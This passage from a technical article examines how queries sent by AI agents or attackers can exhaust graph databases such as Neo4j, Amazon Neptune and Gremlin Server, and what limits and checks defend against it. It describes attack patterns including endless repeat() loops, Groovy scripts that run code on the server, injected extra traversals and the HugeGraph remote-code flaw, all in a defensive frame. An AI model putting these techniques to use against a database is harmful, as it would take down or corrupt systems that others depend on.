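Amazon Neptune is stricter, with a default time limit of two minutes that the owner can change to anything from 10 milliseconds to about 25 days, according to AWS's *Amazon Neptune parameters*. Users can set a shorter limit within a query, using the hint described in AWS's *openCypher query timeout hint*, but they cannot exceed the owner's limit. Neptune Analytics, a separate service for heavier analysis, has a default limit of 30 minutes and a maximum of 60, according to AWS.

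A time limit on each query doesn't cap how many run at once. If an attacker sends one costly query per second and each runs until it times out, a ten-second limit allows 10 to run at once, and a two-minute limit allows 120. Either could be too many for a server with 16 processor cores. A shorter limit helps, but owners also need to restrict how many queries each user can run at the same time. Neo4j's default maximum of 1,000 is shared by all users, so one user could take up most of it.

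Automatic retries can multiply the load without any attacker. By default, Amazon's command-line tool and programming libraries time out after 60 seconds and resend the request, according to AWS's *Best practices for using the Amazon CLI and SDKs with Neptune*. Neptune may still be running the original, which has another minute left, and would then have two copies of the same resource-intensive query. AWS advises developers to turn off automatic retries for long queries and set a longer client timeout. An AI agent that retries after a timeout would cause the same problem.

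Stopping a query can also take longer than the time limit. Neo4j's *Understanding transaction and lock timeouts*, which uses the setting's older name, describes cases where a query seems to hang as if it had no limit, and where the log records its termination only after a long delay.

A generous limit can be expensive even if the service stays up. AWS warns that a serverless Neptune database, which grows automatically with demand, could scale up to a large machine while processing a runaway query. An attacker could use this to run up the owner's bill.

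### Limits on memory, depth and rows

A memory limit stops queries that have to hold a lot of data at once, such as one that sorts ten billion rows or builds every subset of a list. When a transaction exceeds its limit, Neo4j ends it with error *51N73*. By default, a single transaction can use all the memory allotted to transactions, leaving none for the others. An owner can prevent this by setting a lower limit per transaction. AWS's list of Neptune parameters has no comparable setting.

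Memory limits don't stop a query that runs for a long time but uses little memory. For example, a database that counts a billion paths one by one may need to store only the current path and the running total.

Limiting path depth works well when the number of paths grows with each step. With ten outgoing edges per company, reducing the maximum from six steps to three cuts the number of paths from 1,111,110 to 1,110. The software that enforces the limit has to count steps across the whole query, or a user could get around it by joining two three-step patterns end to end. Depth limits don't affect Cartesian products, and they can fail where one node has very many edges. If a parcel company has 100,000 customers, a two-step pattern from one customer through the company to another has $100{,}000 \times 99{,}999$ matches, again about ten billion.

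Row limits are the least reliable of these defences because they restrict the output rather than the work. The Hamiltonian path query was limited to one result and still timed out, since the database had to find a path that passed the filter. A row limit also doesn't help with a query that counts ten billion pairs, because the query returns only one row. If the results are sorted, the database must process every matching row before it can return the first ten. Neo4j's MCP server can also cut off long results before they reach the model, which keeps the model's context window from filling up but happens after the database has done the work.

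Neo4j's shortest-path function usually works quickly by searching from both ends. If the query includes a condition that applies only to the whole path, this method may find nothing, and the database then falls back on an exhaustive search that can be orders of magnitude slower. Owners can forbid the exhaustive search, which Neo4j allows by default, but some queries will then end in an error even though a valid path exists.

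### Checking a query before it runs

Before a database runs a query, it makes a plan and estimates how many rows each step will produce. Neo4j and Neptune Analytics can both show this plan without running the query, and AWS recommends checking it in Neptune Analytics when queries run too long or never finish. Software placed between the language model and the database could read the plan, reject any query whose estimated row count exceeds a set limit, and ask the model for a narrower one.

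This check should easily catch the ten billion pairs of companies and people, because the database keeps a count of each and only needs to multiply them. Estimates are less dependable for paths because they use averages. In a graph of just the parcel company and its 100,000 customers, the average node has about two edges. That average gives an estimate of roughly 400,000 two-step paths, but the true number is about ten billion. Real planners use more detailed statistics, but an attacker who knows which nodes have the most edges can look for queries that the planners underestimate. The check therefore works better alongside a time limit than in place of one.

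A more restrictive approach is to let the model choose only from queries a developer has written in advance. One template might find the owner of a company's supplier, and the model would supply only the company's name, as a parameter. Nobody can then add a pattern or lengthen a path, and the developer can test each template on the nodes with the most edges. But the system can answer only the kinds of question the developer expected. Neo4j rejects this approach for its MCP server because the server is meant to let an agent use everything the query language can do.

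A compromise is to let users build queries from approved parts. Graphify, which Graf designed, accepts structured requests and generates the database query itself, so a request can use only the labels and relations in the schema. But Graf also allows requests to be nested to any depth. Someone could ask for a company's customers, their customers, and so on for six levels, and the number of results would grow as it did with the "supplies" edges, so a tool of this kind also needs a depth limit.

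### Read replicas

Large databases often run on several servers, including replicas, which hold copies of the data and handle reads. Neo4j normally sends read queries to servers other than the one that accepts changes, so a resource-intensive query shouldn't stop other people from updating the graph. If there is no other server, the query runs on the same machine as the updates.

Replicas protect other readers less, because their queries go to the same copies. Neo4j also spreads load by varying the order in which it offers servers, so a user who repeats a costly query may reach a different copy each time. Automatic failover, which replaces a broken server with a working one, doesn't help either, because the same query would cause trouble on the replacement. A contributor answering a question about Neptune on AWS re:Post, Amazon's support forum (*aws neptune automated failover does not happen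 on non responding endpoints*), explains that timeouts and memory errors come from running a particular query, not from the server being unavailable.

A replica is most useful when the owner reserves it for the AI system. A runaway query can then slow the AI system's answers but not the rest of the company's work. Giving the AI system its own login also makes it easier to find the query responsible. Neo4j's Enterprise Edition logs every query by default when it starts and when it finishes, so even a query that never finishes leaves a record. Neptune's logs of slow queries and of all requests are off by default.

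## Queries that exhaust a Gremlin server

As in openCypher, the number of paths in a Gremlin query can grow very quickly. A Gremlin query can also run forever, because the language has no built-in rule against reusing an edge. Some servers let users send program code with a query, which can do far more harm than slowing the database. AI agents can also reach Gremlin servers through the MCP server added in version 3.8.0 of Apache TinkerPop, the open-source project behind Gremlin.

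### Traversers and endless loops

*The Gremlin Graph Traversal Machine and Language* (Rodriguez, 2015) describes a query as a list of steps that traversers carry out. A traverser is a marker that records a place in the graph and the next step to take there. If a traverser at Corvane Cells has ten outgoing "supplies" edges to follow, it splits into ten copies, one for each customer. If there are no such edges, it disappears. The query ends when no traversers are left or when all of them have finished the last step.

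The `repeat()` step sends traversers through the same instructions repeatedly. A user can add `times()` to set the number of rounds or `until()` to set a stopping condition. Without either, a traverser continues until it runs out of edges. That works for a chain of owners that ends at a parent company, but if two companies own shares in each other, the traverser moves back and forth between them and the query never ends.

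A stopping condition may not end a repeated traversal. Suppose a language model writes a query that starts at Halden Motors and repeats until it reaches Brask Capital. If a loop lies on the way and no edge leads from it to Brask, the traversers inside it never meet the condition. A limit on the number of rounds is safer because it ends the repetition whatever the graph contains.

A single traverser looping between two companies needs almost no memory, but it occupies one of the server's threads, and each thread handles one request at a time.

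### Counting a billion paths in 116 moves

The production process from the previous section, with two firms at each of its 30 stages, has 116 edges and $2^{30}$ paths from the first stage to the last. This query counts the paths:

```
g.V().has('Firm', 'stage', 1)
     .repeat(out('DELIVERS_TO')).times(29)
     .count()
```

It can finish almost at once, because Gremlin can merge traversers that have become interchangeable. Each traverser has a number called its bulk, which shows how many traversers it stands for. When several merge, the software adds up their bulks:

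$$\beta(t) = \sum_i \beta(t_i).$$

The query starts with one traverser, with a bulk of 1, at each of the two first-stage firms. Each traverser splits in two, so two arrive at each second-stage firm and merge into one with a bulk of 2. This repeats at every later stage, doubling the bulk each time.

| Stage | Traversers after merging | Bulk of each | Traversers without merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
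| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 2 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 2 | 536,870,912 | 1,073,741,824 |

With merging, the software makes one move for every edge, which is four between each pair of adjacent stages and 116 in total. Without merging, it makes $2^{31} - 4$ moves, or about 2.1 billion, which would take about 36 minutes at a million moves a second.

Rodriguez gives a similar example of a 20-by-20 lattice in which every edge leads right or down. The bottom corner receives 137,846,528,820 traversers, which merge into one. TinkerPop stores the number of merged traversers, called the bulk, in 64 bits, so it can still overflow if a query repeats a step enough times.

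### Steps that prevent merging

Two traversers can merge only if they are at the same place, on the same step and in the same round of the loop, with matching recorded histories. If a query doesn't need the histories, the software leaves them empty, so they always match. If the query needs the full path, every traverser in the production process has a different history and none can merge. Adding `path()` before `count()` in the query above would produce the same number, but the software would have to follow all $2^{30}$ paths separately.

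Rodriguez describes several steps that read a traverser's history:

| Step | Use of the history |
|---|---|
| `path()` | Returns the route the traverser took |
| `simplePath()` | Removes a traverser that has returned to an earlier place |
| `select()` | Goes back to a place that the query labelled earlier |
| `where()`, with labels | Compares places that the query labelled earlier |
| `match()` | Checks that the parts of a pattern agree with each other |

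Not all of these need the full route. If `select()` refers only to the starting firm, software that keeps just that part of the history can still merge traversers that started at the same firm. The production process would then need at most four traversers at each stage, one for each combination of starting firm and current firm.

`simplePath()` is the most awkward step on the list because it is also a common way to prevent endless loops. DataStax's *simplePath* gives an example query that finds everyone connected to a certain person, with no limit on the number of rounds. The query ends only because `simplePath()` removes any traverser that returns to someone it has already visited. The software has to store each route to do this, so the query may have to follow billions of paths before it ends. Setting a maximum number of rounds also guarantees an end, and it still allows traversers to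 be merged.

Running totals can also prevent merging. A traverser can carry a value, called a sack, that changes as it moves. If a query uses the sack to add up tolls along each delivery route, two traversers with different totals can't merge even if they reach the same firm. If the tolls vary enough, nearly every route has its own total, and the number of separate traversers is close to $2^{30}$ again.

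Traversers must also be at the same node at the same time to merge. Gremlin can process them one at a time, so the first has moved on before the next arrives. The `barrier()` step holds traversers back so they can merge, and TinkerPop adds barriers automatically to many queries. It does so only when path tracking is off, according to *TreeStep and MultiQuery support*, a discussion about the graph database JanusGraph. The automatic barriers collect 2,500 traversers at a time by default, according to JanusGraph's *Batch Processing*. That is enough for two firms per stage, but with thousands of firms per stage, traversers at the same firm could fall into different batches and remain separate.

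### Queries that contain a program

TinkerPop's own server, Gremlin Server, can accept a query as a script in Groovy, a general-purpose programming language related to Java. Besides ordinary Gremlin, a script can use the rest of the language, including functions that open files, connect to other computers or shut down the server. Apache TinkerPop's *Gremlin Applications* warns that this lets people run arbitrary code on the server. Its simplest example is an endless loop that does nothing. Each copy takes up a thread without touching the graph, and enough copies stop the server from responding.

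Developers can avoid this by accepting a restricted format:

- **Bytecode**, which TinkerPop 3 uses, represents the query as a list of Gremlin steps instead of program text. It can still include lambdas, which are small pieces of code inside a step, unless the server forbids them.
- **gremlin-lang** is text that has to follow Gremlin's own grammar. The server reads it as Gremlin only, so there is no way to write a Groovy loop or open a file with Java's functions.

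The format a server accepts by default depends on its version. Apache TinkerPop's *TinkerPop 4.0.0* describes a switch from Groovy to gremlin-lang as the default and the removal of bytecode. But version 4.0 was still in beta in July 2026, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Tinkerpop 4.0.0-beta.3* (2026). The current stable line is 3.8, where Groovy remains the default for scripts. Even in 4.0, a client can request Groovy by name, so an owner who wants to exclude scripts should also remove Groovy from the server's list of available languages.

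Groovy also makes it possible to exhaust the server with many queries that each take little compute. The server compiles each new script and keeps the result, and it treats two scripts as different if they differ by a single space. Applications normally avoid repeated compilation by sending the same script with different parameters, but a language model that writes a new query for every question keeps sending new scripts. TinkerPop warns that, without extra settings, the memory for compiled scripts can then grow indefinitely, a problem Gremlin-lang doesn't have.

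Some server owners try to make Groovy safe with a sandbox that blocks dangerous functions. TinkerPop includes two sandboxes but describes them as examples rather than complete protection. In *Gremlin Injection Attacks?*, VanZandt asked on a developer forum how to protect a server from users who send hostile lambdas. A TinkerPop developer answered that he wasn't sure any commercial sandbox had been "bulletproof" and that banning lambdas was probably the best option. He couldn't recall a reported case of Gremlin injection, the equivalent of SQL injection. But attackers have directly accessed a Gremlin interface that let them run commands.

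### CVE-2024-27348 in Apache HugeGraph

Apache HugeGraph is a graph database that supports Gremlin. In April 2024, its developers disclosed a flaw that let a remote attacker run commands on the server through the Gremlin interface. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attributes the flaw to improper access control, according to stack.watch's *Apache HugeGraph-Server RCE prev1.3 via insecure endpoint* (2024).

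The flaw affects versions from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.3.0, on both Java 8 and Java 11. GitLab's *CVE-2024-27348* (2024) repeats the developers' advice to install version 1.3.0, run it on Java 11 and turn on the login system.

CISA later added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. TechRadar's *Apache HugeGraph-Server flaw actively exploited, CISA warns* gives the severity as 9.8 out of 10 and reports that US federal agencies had until 9 October 2024 to install the fix or stop using the product. The vulnerability database GCVE lists exploitation as confirmed on 18 September 2024, about five months after the fix came out. It also lists an attempt on 28 October 2026 against a decoy server that the Shadowserver Foundation runs to observe attackers. This suggests that attackers were still looking for unpatched servers two and a half years after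 the fix, though it doesn't show that anyone broke into a real database.

Depending on the server program's permissions, an attacker who can run commands on the machine could stop the database without sending a resource-heavy query. They could also copy its files, change the stored graph or delete logs kept on the same machine, which would make a false edge harder to trace. Limits on query time and a ban on Gremlin's write steps don't prevent any of this.

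### Time limits and threads

Gremlin Server has a time limit by default, unlike Neo4j. These are the main defaults in TinkerPop's documentation for version 4.0:

| Gremlin Server setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Time for one request | 30 seconds |
| Threads that run queries | One per processor |
| Requests waiting for a thread | 8,192 |
| Size of one request | 10,485,760 bytes (10 MB) |
| Login | Not required |
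| Connections | From the same machine only |
| Log of who sent each query | Off |

The 30-second limit covers both running the query and going through its results. TinkerPop recommends combining a short general limit with longer ones for particular queries. Because a request can set its own limit, the general limit is, as with Neo4j, a weak defence against someone who writes their own requests.

When a query reaches its time limit, the server tries to interrupt it and ignores any result it later produces. Ordinary Gremlin traversals usually respond to the interruption, so the endless loop between two companies should stop. A Groovy loop may keep running after the user gets a timeout message, which leaves the thread busy, possibly until somebody restarts the server. TinkerPop has a setting that adds interruption checks to Groovy scripts, and the empty loop does time out when this setting is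 on.

Even when every query stops on time, the server is easy to block because it has few threads. With eight processors there are eight threads, and eight slow requests occupy all of them for 30 seconds. An attacker who sends one about every four seconds can keep nearly all the threads busy. Other people's requests wait in the queue, and the server rejects new ones when the queue is full. Adding threads helps only if the machine has enough processing power for the extra queries.

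A simple query can also occupy a thread if its results are large and the client reads them slowly. When the buffer for outgoing results fills, the server pauses sending, but the thread stays occupied. TinkerPop advises developers to request only the data they need.

Limiting request size does little against the queries in this section, which are shorter than 100 characters. It helps more against very long traversals, which can use up the memory reserved for nested steps and fail. A ten-megabyte limit allows well over a million steps, so an owner whose normal queries are a few hundred characters long can set a much lower one.

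### Banning steps and lambdas

TinkerPop can also apply rules, called strategies, to a query before it runs. One blocks every step that changes the graph, another blocks lambdas, and a third blocks programs that analyse the whole graph. An owner can also restrict users to part of the graph, which limits how far a query can spread. None of the strategies that TinkerPop recommends for access control limits how many times `repeat()` can run, so an owner would have to add that check, for example by rejecting any `repeat()` without `times()` and capping the number of rounds.

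Strategies protect the server only if users can't remove them. The gremlin-lang grammar in TinkerPop 4.0 accepts `withoutStrategies()`, which removes them, so the owner has to block it too. TinkerPop also warns that its authorisation system doesn't work in the first 4.0 beta, because it relied on bytecode. It considers such controls hardly feasible for Groovy scripts in any version, because a script has full access to the environment the server runs in.

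Amazon Neptune avoids the problem by not running Groovy. According to Amazon Web Services' *Gremlin standards compliance in Amazon Neptune*, every text query must start with `g`, the object from which Gremlin traversals begin, and Neptune rejects Java functions and lambdas. Alibaba Cloud's graph database also rejects Groovy lambdas, according to the company's *Gremlin compatibility*. Neptune's two-minute time limit applies to Gremlin as well as openCypher. Sessions, which let a client send several related requests, end after ten minutes.

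Even with these restrictions, pasting a visitor's text into a query is unsafe. Neptune doesn't support parameters in text queries, and Amazon says developers can write the values into the query instead, but that advice is about performance. Neptune accepts several traversals in one request, separated by semicolons, so a visitor whose text ends the intended query early could add another that deletes nodes or searches the whole graph. The application has to check the text or build the query with one of the Gremlin programming libraries, which keep values separate from steps.

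Neptune also allows the `io()` step, which lets a query read a graph file from a web address. An attacker with write access could use it to load many false edges at once, so owners should include it in their checks even though it can't run code.

### openCypher and Gremlin compared

| | openCypher | Gremlin |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | A path can't reuse an edge, so a search of a finite graph must end, though it may take centuries | `repeat()` can follow a loop forever unless the query or the server stops it |
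| Path growth | Each path is a separate match | Merging can make counting cheap, but tracking full paths brings back the whole cost |
| Code execution | No general program code in the language, but add-on procedures may reach files or networks | Groovy scripts can run code on the server; gremlin-lang and Neptune's text queries can't |
| Default time limit | None in Neo4j; two minutes in Neptune | 30 seconds in Gremlin Server; two minutes in Neptune |
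| Other limits | Memory and number of transactions in Neo4j | Threads, queue length, request size and banned steps in Gremlin Server |
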